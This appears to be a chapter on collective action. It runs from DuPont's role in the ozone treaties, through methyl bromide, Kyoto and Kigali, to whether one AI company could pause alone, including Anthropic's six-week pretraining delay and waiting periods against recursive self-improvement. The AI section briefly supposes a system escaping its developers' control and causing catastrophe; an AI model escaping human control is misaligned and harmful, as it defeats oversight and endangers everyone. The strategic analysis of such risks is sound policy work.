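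### Three weeks in March 1988

In February 1988 three senators asked DuPont to keep its old promise and stop making CFCs. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, refused on 4 March, writing that the evidence did not point to a need for dramatic cuts. On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists convened by NASA, reported that ozone over the Northern Hemisphere had fallen by 1.7 to 3 per cent. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry, and he and Steed advised the company to cut back production. DuPont announced on 24 March that it would phase out CFCs completely.

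The speed of this reversal is the best evidence for DuPont's claim that it followed the science. Joseph Glas, the head of its Freon division, wrote later that year in *Du Pont's position on CFCs* that the company's position had evolved with the best available scientific information. Another official told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the decision.

That may be true, but Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the company had settled the financial question in 1986, when it began to move towards substitutes. Falkner adds that the panel's report did not require any particular policy. Most companies that used CFCs read the same findings and went on defending the Protocol as it stood. He thinks DuPont saw that stricter rules were coming and wanted to help design an orderly phase-out. Its vice-president for external affairs also warned colleagues that another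 producer might announce first and get the credit.

The new evidence probably determined when DuPont acted, and the company could afford to act because of its earlier investment. The promise was also less of a sacrifice than it sounded, because the target date was the end of the century, by which time the Protocol would have halved production anyway.

### Why the law had to apply everywhere

CFCs were a bulk chemical that several companies could make cheaply. Substitutes needed more complicated processes and plants costing hundreds of millions of dollars, so fewer companies could make them, and margins would be higher. Maxwell and Briscoe report that producers expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much as the two most common CFCs. Customers could afford this because the chemical was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator or an air conditioner. But no customer would pay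 the higher price while a competitor could still buy CFCs. DuPont said in 1986 that neither the market nor regulation had provided the incentive to start producing substitutes.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the profit from a substitute depended on the law. A company sells 100 tonnes of CFCs a year at a profit of $100 a tonne. It could make a profit of $1,000 a tonne on a substitute, but only customers who cannot get CFCs will buy it. The company would sell 40 tonnes of the substitute a year if every producing country banned CFCs and 25 tonnes if only the United States did. The table gives its yearly profit for two possible costs of research and new plants.

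| | Research and plants cost $20,000 a year | They cost $32,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| No ban, and the company keeps selling CFCs | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| No ban, but the company switches to the substitute | −$20,000 | −$32,000 |
| Only the United States bans CFCs | $5,000 | −$7,000 |
| Every producing country bans CFCs | $20,000 | $8,000 |

Whatever the research costs, the company loses if it switches on its own, because its customers go to its rivals. It also does better under a worldwide ban than under an American one. The cost of research determines only whether a worldwide ban is better for the company than no ban.

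Maxwell and Briscoe's account fits the lower cost. They argue that a main reason DuPont supported regulation was that it could turn a barely profitable business into a lucrative one. Falkner's account fits the higher cost. He writes that the producers never found a solution in which everybody won, and that regulation was very much a second-best outcome for them. They lost a profitable niche that they had spent more than ten years trying to keep.

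DuPont's conduct before 1988 fits Falkner's view better. If the company had expected to gain from a rapid worldwide phase-out, it would have had little reason to ask for 20 to 30 years or to object to a 50 per cent cut. After committing to substitutes, however, it behaved as Maxwell and Briscoe would predict. It spent more than $30 million on substitutes in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989, the largest research programme of any producer, and by 1991 its executives were urging the EPA to speed up the phase-out. A company that has paid for new plants loses money for as long as customers can still buy the old product.

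On either account, DuPont had reason to want worldwide limits once it expected American ones. Such limits were a public good for the few companies that could make substitutes, since a company such as ICI could sell in the new market whether or not it had helped to create it. DuPont was privileged with respect to regulation in the sense that it stood to gain enough to pay for scientific and political work on its own, much as Olson's large property owner pays to lobby for a tax cut that benefits everybody.

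DuPont was not privileged with respect to the ozone layer. If it had stopped making CFCs on its own, it would have lost the business, other producers could have supplied many of its customers, and the prevented skin cancers would have added nothing to its profits. The United States, by contrast, could gain by cutting its own emissions because it counted the health of its whole population as a benefit.

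### Expired patents and a hidden breakthrough

The lack of patent protection for CFCs helps to explain why they earned so little, but not why DuPont turned against them when it did. Manufacturers first sold CFCs around 1930, so the basic patents would have expired decades before 1986. This supports what DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe, that patents had played no part in the decision, though the officials had an obvious interest in saying so. Expired patents are nonetheless a popular explanation for the change. Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP during the negotiations, gave a version of it in 1990, when he said the industry had supported the Protocol because CFCs no longer had patent protection and new compounds would be more profitable.

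European producers feared that DuPont had found a way to make substitutes and wanted a treaty that would put its competitors out of business. They reluctantly accepted the idea of a worldwide limit, but only at a level that left room for growth. Benedick, for his part, accused some European companies in February 1987 of trying to prolong the negotiations for short-term profits.

Parson considers the story of a secret breakthrough false. He traces it to a 1993 article that drew on interviews with ICI executives and, he says, repeated their claims uncritically. His description matches Maxwell and Sanford Weiner's article on the British response. By 1997 Maxwell and Briscoe mentioned a breakthrough only as something European producers had feared.

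The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., quoted in *Lost in ozone again* (2011), thought Parson had overstated his case. He pointed out that in 1976 DuPont had identified HFC-134a, which became the leading substitute, and that in 1980 it had patented a way to make it. The company also applied for more than 20 patents on alternatives shortly before and after the Protocol. This shows that DuPont had a head start, but it was hardly a secret, because patents are public and the company had published its findings on alternatives in 1980.

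A chemical that might work also needed years of preparation before it could be sold. DuPont estimated in 1986 that substitutes would need about five years of toxicity tests, plant construction and changes to equipment. In March 1987 Commerce Department officials complained that the EPA's plans depended on 134a, a "mysterious substance" from an unknown source. As late as August 1988, The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes* reported that nobody had found alternatives as efficient or durable as CFCs.

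Dugoua tested the idea of a hidden breakthrough by counting American patents that mention any of 14 likely substitutes. If companies had been holding back finished inventions, they should have rushed to patent them once the treaty was signed, before a competitor did. But the number of patents, which was low and flat before 1987, rose only gradually afterwards, with a statistically significant increase from 1989. Patent counts cannot rule out a single important invention at one company, but they fit Parson's account of many small advances that followed the decision to regulate.

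### Customers and former allies

Maxwell and Briscoe call the partnership between DuPont and environmental groups a coalition of "the green and the greedy". They advise regulators to look for similar coalitions, because new rules rarely affect every company in an industry equally, and companies that expect to gain can be useful supporters. The ozone case also suggests that pressure can lead such a company to want regulation. Environmentalists had sued the EPA and called for immediate cuts, and DuPont supported a treaty largely because of the threat of American rules.

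The coalition did not last long. Congress imposed a windfall profits tax on CFCs at the urging of environmental groups. Limits on production had made the remaining supply more valuable, and the tax took part of that gain from the producers. Environmental groups also turned against HCFCs, substitutes that harm the ozone layer, though less than CFCs do. DuPont had hoped to use HCFCs to meet up to 40 per cent of future CFC demand. It told Congress that even the possibility of regulation would discourage investment, but in 1990 Congress limited HCFCs and provided for an eventual ban on the most widely used one.

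Many customers found that they did not need a new chemical from DuPont. European spray-can makers switched to hydrocarbons, which were cheaper than HCFCs. Electronics companies, which had used the solvent CFC-113 to clean circuit boards, turned to water-based cleaning or changed their processes so that the boards needed no cleaning. Chemical producers had expected CFC-113 to be especially hard to replace, but world consumption of it fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992, and DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business as a result. In Germany, Greenpeace promoted a refrigerator that used hydrocarbons, and by 1996 hydrocarbon models had 90 per cent of the household market there.

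DuPont kept its influence where customers still depended on it. Makers of refrigerators and air conditioners had long worked closely with the chemical companies, and most waited for them to supply a replacement. The American car industry waited so long that it risked running short of CFCs. It had 140 million cars on the road with air conditioners that needed them, and DuPont planned to stop producing them in 1994. The government asked the company to continue for another year.

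Falkner uses the term "technological power" for a company's ability to influence what governments consider feasible by choosing which technologies to develop. Governments negotiating over ozone had no research programmes of their own to find substitutes, and the UN panel that advised them on how quickly they could stop using CFCs included industry experts. But DuPont's customers also had this power. Electronics firms weakened the producers' case for delay by showing that they could manage without CFC-113.

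### Whether the Protocol would have passed without DuPont

Maxwell and Briscoe call DuPont's decision to support international regulation the critical moment of the whole controversy. Declassified papers show that American officials found the industry's new position useful. When State Department officials sought authority to negotiate in late 1986, they noted that the Alliance had reversed its total opposition to controls. In June 1987, while other departments were trying to weaken the American position, Shultz defended it in a letter to the attorney general. He pointed out that American industry now officially supported at least a global freeze. He added that, judging from contacts with industry, companies could make a 20 per cent cut with existing products and processes, and that the schedule left enough time to develop substitutes for a further 30 per cent.

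The change of position by DuPont and the Alliance countered the strongest economic objection to the treaty. If they had still opposed all limits, officials who wanted a weaker agreement could have cited the industry's warnings, and European governments would have had less reason to think American companies could adapt.

The administration also faced pressures that did not depend on DuPont. These included the lawsuit against the EPA and bills in both houses of Congress that would have cut American use by up to 95 per cent. Benedick (1987) reminded his superiors of the bills in *Domestic Policy Council Meeting on Protocol to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*. The Domestic Policy Council also warned Reagan that Congress and the courts might force the country to act alone. The 50 per cent cut he approved went well beyond the freeze American producers had accepted. DuPont's support may have helped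 make a treaty possible, but it does not explain why the cuts were that large.

It is also hard to imagine the same negotiations with DuPont still opposed, because the prospect of American regulation gave both officials and the company a reason to want a treaty. Had DuPont resisted for longer, the agreement would probably have come later or been weaker. The United States might have made its own cuts in CFCs first, which would have pushed DuPont towards worldwide rules.

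DuPont may have had more effect on what happened after the Protocol was signed. Lee Thomas, the head of the EPA, said its phase-out announcement was an "unmistakable signal" that substitutes could soon be available. He first called for a complete phase-out in September 1988, six months after DuPont's announcement, as the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported. Hoechst, the largest German producer, accepted an eventual phase-out that December and in April 1989 set a target of 1995. By then the European Community and President Bush had said they would end the use of CFCs by 2000. The parties to the Protocol agreed to that date in London in 1990.

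The sequence alone doesn't prove that the others were following DuPont. The Ozone Trends Panel had given them all the same new evidence, and Hoechst was also responding to a German parliamentary commission that had called for a 95 per cent cut. The dispute over HCFCs is clearer evidence of the producers' influence, because there they wanted something the scientific evidence did not support. When the parties met in Copenhagen in 1992, environmentalists wanted an early end to HCFCs, while DuPont and Atochem wanted more time. The United States and France supported the companies, and the parties allowed HCFCs in air conditioners for large buildings until 2030.

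## Cases that separate a dominant player from small numbers

Many conditions favoured the ozone agreement of 1987 at once, so we can't tell from it which were needed. Only a few producing countries mattered, the largest user of CFCs wanted strict limits, and the leading chemical company had stopped opposing all controls. Some of these conditions were missing in four other cases: the years of stalemate before 1986, the ozone treaty's attempt to end the use of a pesticide, the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, and the 2016 amendment that extended the ozone treaty to refrigerants that warm the climate.

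### The stalemate of 1978 to 1985

Almost the same players that agreed to limit CFCs in 1987 had failed to agree on any limits in the previous decade. The main governments were the United States and the European Community, and a handful of companies, including DuPont and ICI, made most of the CFCs. If a small number of players had been enough for an agreement, they could have reached one by 1980.

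The United States had also acted alone. Its 1978 ban on aerosols covered about half of the country's CFC use, and some other countries restricted aerosols too. But other uses kept growing, and by about 1983 world production had returned to its 1974 peak. In 1983 the United States called for an international ban on non-essential aerosols. Other governments wanted it to be voluntary, and the Soviet Union opposed even that. The Vienna Convention of 1985 set no limits on CFCs.

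Over the same period the American share of world CFC use fell to about 27 per cent. The agreement came when the largest user was less dominant than before, which is hard to explain by size alone. The agreement also only partly fits the model by Stone and colleagues. The coalition was broad, as they predict for a weaker leader, but it required far more of its members than anything the United States had proposed in 1983.

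The stalemate is a weaker test of how a dominant player with a large stake behaves, because American officials did not act as though their country had a large stake. The United States may have had as much to lose in 1980 as in 1987, but its government had less reason to believe it. After Ronald Reagan took office in 1981, the EPA let the issue drop for about two years. Scientists were then lowering their estimates of future ozone loss. Public pressure was slight, and no environmental group attended the conference that adopted the Vienna Convention.

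Within two years, scientists had reported the ozone hole, American regulation had become more likely and DuPont had changed its position. Any of these could explain the change, but the number of players can't, because it had stayed about the same.

### Methyl bromide, where the United States wanted exemptions

Farmers use methyl bromide gas to sterilise soil before planting, and shippers use it to kill pests in traded goods. The gas releases bromine, which destroys ozone far more effectively than chlorine does. In 1991 the United States used about 25,000 tonnes, almost 40 per cent of the world total, and about half of that went to tomatoes in Florida and strawberries in California. Production was also concentrated, and when the parties took up the issue the main manufacturers were two American companies, two French and one Israeli.

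At first the United States pushed for a rapid phase-out of methyl bromide. The Clean Air Act required the country to end the use of any substance with more than a fifth of the ozone-depleting power of the main CFC, and scientists at the time estimated that methyl bromide had about seven tenths. American growers would therefore lose the chemical whatever other countries did. In 1992 the American government proposed that industrialised countries stop using it by 2000 and developing countries by 2010. France and Israel opposed any restrictions, and the parties agreed only to a freeze.

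In 1997 they set a deadline of 2005 for industrialised countries, with cuts of 25 per cent by 1999, 50 per cent by 2001 and 70 per cent by 2003. The United States later moved its own deadline from 2001 to 2005 to match, which removed the disadvantage its growers had faced. From then on it mainly sought exemptions.

The treaty made exemptions for methyl bromide easier to get than exemptions for CFCs. A country that wanted to keep using a CFC had to show that the use was necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society. For methyl bromide, it needed to find only that there were no feasible alternatives and that going without would cause a "significant market disruption". The European Union tried to tighten this wording and failed. The treaty's technical committee reported in 1998 that alternatives existed for 95 per cent of uses, but its members disagreed sharply about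 the alternatives for strawberries.

At a meeting in Nairobi in 2003, the other parties refused the American request. The American delegation warned that the refusal could break up the domestic coalition that supported the country's participation in international bodies. This warning came close to a threat to leave. The parties later allowed almost 10,000 tonnes for American strawberries and tomatoes in 2005, nearly two fifths of the country's total use in 1991. American exemptions for 2007 still exceeded 5,000 tonnes, compared with 700 for the European Union, the next largest. The American share of all exemptions rose from almost half in 2005 to over 90 per cent in 2009.

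A dominant player could thus loosen the rules for itself, but it did not stop the phase-out elsewhere. Its share of exemptions rose while its tonnage fell, because other countries gave up the chemical faster.

The United States had something to gain from ending methyl bromide use. Scientists estimated in the mid-1990s that stopping it by 2001 would do more for the ozone layer than any other measure still available. Economists who counted the costs and benefits to society as a whole found a phase-out worthwhile. Other economists, with funding from the California Strawberry Commission, estimated the losses to growers, who feared competition from China and elsewhere. The government used those estimates to support its requests. For a treaty, a country's stake is the one its government acts on, and this can be the stake of a small industry.

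The manufacturers of methyl bromide also had no replacement to sell, so none of them stood to gain from a ban as DuPont might from a ban on CFCs. They joined the technical committee and, with many users, fought to have it conclude that there were no alternatives. We therefore can't tell from this case whether the American government's position or the lack of a commercial substitute did more to delay the phase-out. The case does show that alarm about the ozone layer was not enough to prevent the delay, because the Antarctic hole was close to its record size in 2005, the year the exemptions began.

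### Kyoto, where the United States expected to lose

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required developed countries to limit their greenhouse gas emissions. According to figures Sunstein cites, the United States produced between a fifth and a quarter of world emissions, not far below its 27 per cent share of the use of ozone-depleting CFCs in 1987.

Its expected gains were very different. According to the analyses that Sunstein considers most influential, the United States would have spent a great deal and gained little by complying alone, and would still have lost on balance if every party had complied. On these estimates, it was not a privileged member in Olson's sense, and it would have been better off without the treaty even if its participation had guaranteed everyone else's.

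The Senate voted 95 to 0 in 1997 against joining an agreement of this kind, and President George W. Bush cited that vote when he rejected the Protocol in 2001. One of the main analyses that Sunstein uses, by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer, appeared in 2000, so it can't have influenced the senators. Some studies from the Clinton administration had put the cost much lower, and critics argued that the prominent estimates understated the benefits of slowing climate change. Sunstein takes no side in this dispute, but claims that officials in both parties thought the treaty was a bad deal.

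The Kyoto Protocol came into force in 2005 without the United States, after Russia ratified it. By the time Sunstein wrote, more than 130 countries had joined, but many were not meeting their obligations, and China had none. The absence of the United States may have weakened the others' commitment. It is also possible that many of them faced the same poor balance of costs and benefits as the United States and would have fallen short anyway.

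The number of players differed less between Montreal and Kyoto than one might expect, at least among states. In projections Sunstein cites, China was expected to produce nearly a quarter of world emissions by 2025, so two countries would have accounted for a large part of the total. But almost every industry burns fossil fuels, whereas only a few companies made CFCs. Sunstein adds that enforcement was a more serious problem for Kyoto than for Montreal. The two cases therefore differ in the dominant state's stake, but also in the cost of substitutes and the penalty for staying out.

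### The Kigali Amendment

Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which warm the climate hundreds to thousands of times as strongly as carbon dioxide, according to Harvard EELP's *Hydrofluorocarbons and the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol*, a guide to American regulation.

Micronesia and Mauritius first proposed adding HFCs to the ozone treaty in 2009, and the United States, Canada and Mexico made their own proposals. The Obama administration helped raise $80 million from governments and foundations to bring in reluctant countries. In October 2016, in Kigali, Rwanda, the parties agreed that developed countries would cut HFC production and consumption by 85 per cent by 2036. Most developing countries have until 2045 to cut theirs by 80 per cent, and a smaller group has until 2047 to cut theirs by 85 per cent (UN Environment Ozone Secretariat, *Kigali Amendment*,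 2026).

The United States helped lead the negotiations but did not lead in replacing HFCs. Rabe (2026), in *Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking*, credits Nordic countries and then the European Union with the early steps. The European Union reduced its HFCs by more than 40 per cent between 2015 and 2023. By 2020, over 26,000 European supermarkets had stopped using HFCs, compared with about 600 in the United States.

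Other countries also went ahead before the United States had ratified. The amendment needed only 20 ratifications to take effect, with no minimum share of world consumption, and it came into force in January 2019. In 2022 the United States became the 138th country to join (Schonhardt, 2025, *5 things to know about Trump’s attacks on the Montreal Protocol*). But the earlier members had reason to expect it to follow. The first Trump administration endorsed the amendment in 2017, according to Inside Climate News' *This Is One International Climate Agreement Trump Supports*, and in 2020 Congress passed the AIM Act, which required the same 85 per cent cut.

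### What American producers wanted

American companies supported the amendment for reasons much like DuPont's in the 1980s. Some had already developed the next generation of refrigerants. The US Chamber of Commerce told Schonhardt that the transition would open up foreign markets and let American firms compete on equal terms.

State rules gave companies another reason to want a national law. After a court blocked federal regulation of HFCs in 2017, 13 states passed their own laws, so manufacturers faced requirements that varied by state. The AIM Act prevented new state rules on some uses for five years. The Senate approved the Kigali Amendment in September 2022 by 69 votes to 27.

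This support did not extend to every regulation. Chemours, which took over DuPont's refrigerant business, challenged a 2023 rule in court, according to Harvard EELP. Refrigerant makers and contractors had challenged an earlier rule.

### American participation in 2026

The United States is still a party to the amendment. *10 Years After Kigali* (Kaur, Doniger and colleagues, 2026), an article for an environmental group, listed it among the members in October. But the second Trump administration had announced in January that it would withdraw the country from the UN climate convention, as PennFuture's *United States becomes the only nation to foolishly walk away* (2026) reported.

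In May the administration relaxed its domestic rules on HFCs, which Trump called "ridiculous", according to AFP's *Trump eases 'ridiculous' curbs on greenhouse gases used in refrigerants* (2026). The earlier rules limited refrigerants in new supermarket systems to 150 or 300 times the warming power of carbon dioxide. EPA's *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* (2026) raises the limit to 1,400 times until 2032. The agency says it is still carrying out everything the AIM Act requires, and the Act's overall 85 per cent cut remains law.

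Many of the companies affected did not want this relief. *EPA’s HFC delay tests Trump’s made in America agenda* (Chemnick, 2026) reported a backlash from American manufacturers. A distributors' association warned that the change would raise demand for HFCs while the law was reducing their supply, according to *EPA Revises Refrigerant Rules, Ends R-410A Installation Deadline* (Contracting Business). But one refrigeration company sued the EPA for not relaxing the rules enough, according to *The Trump Administration Praised a Georgia Manufacturer* (McKenna, 2026).

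Access to foreign markets gives American companies another reason to want the United States to stay in the agreement. Rabe notes that a country that fails to comply could lose this access, and that keeping it remains a priority for the industry. The United States is now under pressure from trade restrictions like those that once pressured other reluctant countries.

The clearest American withdrawal has been from the Multilateral Fund. The United States historically provided about a quarter of its revenue, but Congress has halted the payments. An expert panel estimated that the Fund needed between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). In November the parties approved $695 million, EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reported. That is at least 43 per cent below the panel's estimate, so the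 loss of the American contribution could not account for the whole gap.

Countries have kept joining, and allAfrica reports that 176 of the treaty's 198 parties had ratified the amendment by mid-November. According to the UN Environment Ozone Secretariat, world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. These figures predate the latest American changes, so they can't show how well the amendment works without American support. Rabe expects any disruption from the United States to be significant but not fatal, because the technology and much of the policy now come from elsewhere.

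### Size, stake and substitutes

The table compares the four cases with the successful negotiations of 1986 and 1987.

| Case | Major players | American stake | Outcome | Main confounding factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs, 1978–85 | Two main sides and a handful of producers | Probably large, but officials doubted it | No binding limits, and CFC use recovered | The ozone hole was unknown until 1985, and companies had shelved their work on substitutes |
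| CFCs, 1986–87 | The same | Large, and officials increasingly accepted it | A 50 per cent cut | The ozone hole and the prospect of substitutes came at about the same time |
| Methyl bromide, 1992–2009 | Five main producers in three countries | Growers wanted to keep using it | A 2005 deadline with large American exemptions | Producers had no substitute to sell |
| Kyoto, 1997–2005 | Two very large emitters and many others | Officials expected a net loss | A treaty without the United States, and poor compliance | Fossil fuels were much harder to replace |
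| Kigali, 2016–26 | At least four large economies: the United States, the European Union, China and India | Manufacturers expected to gain, but government support varied | 176 ratifications, and HFC use fell in 2024 | The treaty already had a fund, trade rules and expert panels |

A single failure can refute the claim that a condition is enough for an agreement. The stalemate shows that neither a small number of players nor unilateral cuts by the largest player is enough. Showing that a condition was necessary is much harder, and the ozone hole, the threat of American regulation and the companies' return to substitutes were not independent of one another.

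In most of the cases, the American government also wanted what the producers wanted, but in two episodes they differed. In 1992 the government sought to end the use of methyl bromide, although its makers had no replacement, and obtained only a freeze. In 2026 the government is relaxing its HFC rules, although many manufacturers have invested in alternatives, and the country remains in the treaty with its main phase-down law intact. Both episodes suggest that producers have influence independent of the government's. In the second, however, the law may have survived only because repealing it requires Congress.

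The cases give more support to an explanation based on what the dominant player wants than to one based on its size. The United States accounted for roughly a quarter to two fifths of the relevant use or emissions in each case, but it pressed for strict rules on CFCs, sought exemptions for methyl bromide and stayed out of Kyoto. These are not independent tests, because the United States is the dominant state in every row and only Kyoto falls outside the ozone treaty.

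## Whether one leading AI company or state could play the same part

The United States stood to gain from its own CFC cuts, and countries that stayed out of the treaty risked losing trade. Whether a leading AI company or state has a similar stake and leverage depends on which good it would provide. It could find methods that make AI systems safer, hold back from building dangerous ones, or help establish common rules. It may have good reason to do one of these on its own but not the others.

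### Methods, restraint and rules

A safety method is close to a best-shot good. If one company finds a reliable way to check that a model is pursuing the aims its developers intended, it can publish the method and everyone else can copy it. The company can also use the method itself, so it may gain enough to justify funding the research on its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argues that other companies can adopt safety techniques once someone publishes them. But they may choose not to, because some techniques would make every adopter's models slower or more expensive, just as CFC substitutes cost more than CFCs.

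Restraint in AI development is closer to a weakest-link good, because the first dangerous system will appear when the least restrained developer able to build one does so. American CFC cuts kept some chlorine out of the air whatever other countries did. But if a leading AI company holds back and a rival builds the same system three months after the leader would have, the leader's restraint has delayed the system by only three months.

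The weakest-link rule fits some dangers better than others. Amodei argues that when many developers can build powerful AI, the risk depends on how carefully each of them does it. His claim is most plausible for misuse. If criminals can choose among five poorly guarded models, they have fewer options each time a developer secures one. The claim is less plausible for a system that escapes its developers' control, since one such system might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

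A company cannot provide common rules by itself. It can pay to lobby for them, as Olson's large property owner did for a tax cut, but a government has to adopt and enforce them, and it can directly bind only the companies under its jurisdiction. The answers in the table are inferences from collective action theory.

| Good | Would a leader gain by providing it alone? | Would that be enough? |
|---|---|---|
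| A safety method that others can copy | Often, because it also uses the method | Only if others find it cheap enough to adopt |
| Restraint in building dangerous systems | For about as long as its lead lasts | Not once a rival catches up |
| Common rules | It may gain from lobbying for them | No, because governments must adopt them |

### How long a leader could afford to wait

An example with invented numbers shows why the length of the lead matters. A leading company is ready to build a dangerous system. A domestic rival will be able to build it in 3 months and a foreign rival in 9. Each month that nobody has the system is worth 10 to every company, because safety researchers can use the time, and each month that a company holds back costs it 6 in lost business. A rival that takes part holds back until the leader goes ahead. The table gives the leader's net gain.

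| Leader waits | Neither rival takes part | Domestic rival takes part | Both rivals take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 9 months | −24 | 36 | 36 |
| 24 months | −114 | −54 | 96 |

The leader gains by waiting 3 months whatever the others do. If it waits 9 months alone, it still gets only 3 months of safety, worth 30, but loses 54 by waiting. The same company can therefore be a privileged member for a short delay but not for a long one. Hardin's k, the smallest number of members who would gain by acting without the rest, is 1 for a wait of 3 months, 2 for 9 months and 3 for two years.

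In this version the foreign rival has no reason to free ride. Suppose the others are willing to wait two years. If the rival builds the system as soon as it can, it gets 90 from the first 9 months. If it holds back for the other 15 months, it gets 240 but loses 90 by waiting, which leaves 150. The companies have a problem of trust, as is usual with weakest-link goods.

The result changes if there is a reward for being first. Suppose the foreign rival would win a market worth 100 by building the system before anyone else. Rushing ahead is now worth 190 to the rival and holding back is still worth 150, so the rival will wait only if rushing carries a penalty of more than 40. Commercial competition and military rivalry both reward being first in this way, which makes restraint harder than the weakest-link rule alone implies.

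The example also assumes that the rivals keep advancing at the same speed while the leader pauses. If they depend on copying the leader, its pause slows them too, so it can pause for longer than its lead before they catch up.

### Anthropic's change of policy and its six-week delay

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, though it later went some way back towards unilateral restraint. In November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build self-improving AI while warning against it. The organisers cited the February decision, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

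In his essay published on 30 November, Amodei considers a pause infeasible. He also considers it undesirable because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology will bring great benefits, and companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, which leaves the decision to the company's own judgement.

In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. The passage appears in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The delay was mainly meant to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend,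 and its security against theft. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. He could extend it if he is not satisfied with progress by January, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. By his figures, the delay may use up a large part of any lead Anthropic has over its American rivals, but much less of the American lead over China. This fits the example, in which a leader acting alone would wait only a short time.

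The delay probably postpones danger by much less than six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated a median postponement of only 2 to 3 days. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the group says its model probably underestimates the effect slightly, but notes that Anthropic's research continues while the training run is delayed.

Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, to improve later ones. Amodei proposed an industry-wide legal minimum of perhaps 60 to 90 days. These waits target recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated how long these waits would delay superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more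 capable than people. The table compares their results with Lifland's.

| | 14-day wait | Longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | About 2 weeks later | About 2 months later, for 60–90 days |
| Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | About 4 weeks later | 3.5 to 5 months later, for 60–90 days |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days later | 126 days later, for 60 days |

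Both sets of figures come from the AI Futures Project's model, so they are not independent, and both assume that developers keep to the waiting period as AI research accelerates. Gould and Bostock say the effect is limited because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. They contrast their result with Amodei's earlier argument that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years.

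Outsiders also found it hard to judge how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining a model and would have spent the time refining it anyway. Another replied that if the delay were a pretence, someone inside the company would expose it after such a public statement. A third pointed out that Anthropic was also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety work, which may matter more than the six-week delay.

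### Losing ground or setting an example

The lawyer Shlomit Wagman chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering. In *The Pope and Anthropic agree* (2026), she writes that a company that slows down when a rival does not "has simply lost ground" and has not made the world safer. She says the same of states whose rivals make no comparable commitment. Her conclusion holds in the example if the leader waits longer than its lead, but it is too strong for a shorter wait, which does delay the first dangerous system.

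RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, made a related argument with probabilities. Suppose a company thinks things have an 80 per cent chance of going well if it builds advanced AI quickly, and a 60 per cent chance if someone else does. Stopping alone then looks like a bad bet, because someone else would build the AI instead.

That argument assumes the other companies will carry on. Suppose instead that a halt by one company might persuade all the others to stop too, until the chance of success reached 95 per cent (an invented figure). Halting would be the better choice if the probability of persuading them was above 57 per cent. The disagreement is therefore largely about how rivals would respond.

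Every company can also make this argument. If each of three companies gives itself an 80 per cent chance and each of its two rivals 60 per cent, none of them will stop, although at most one can be right that its chance is the highest.

Amodei thinks a leader can change what its rivals do. He calls this a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic adopts a responsible practice and market pressures lead others to match it. He asks job candidates who choose Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He thinks something similar sometimes happens with customers and the media.

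This evidence comes from the head of the company whose strategy it supports. Even if the account is accurate, the pressure should work best for practices that recruits value and rivals can adopt without losing much. A testing method meets the second condition, but a long pause could leave a company that copied it behind its competitors.

In the study of unequal players by Glöckner and colleagues, other members cooperated more when the strong player was making a sacrifice. A leading AI company's example might therefore encourage more cooperation if the company gives something up than if it does what already suits it. Delaying a model may count as a sacrifice, but adopting a practice that helps the company recruit staff is not much of one. This is an inference from small groups playing for small stakes.

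Being ahead in AI has a drawback that the ozone case lacked. An American company that cut CFCs early did not lead others to make more of them, except by leaving them customers. Amodei acknowledges that a leading AI company can do more to raise others' standards but also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic leads its rivals to join both the race towards superintelligence and the race towards better safety practices. He thinks the safety gains don't justify the added speed, because he finds even the best current practices inadequate and because, as Amodei concedes, a company can still set an example from second place.

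The spread of outside evaluation may be a small success for the strategy. In the autumn, Anthropic committed to embedding independent evaluators with roughly the access of an employee. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on 29 September that called for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. But the accord followed an alarming run of safety failures, which gave the companies another reason to promise more checks.

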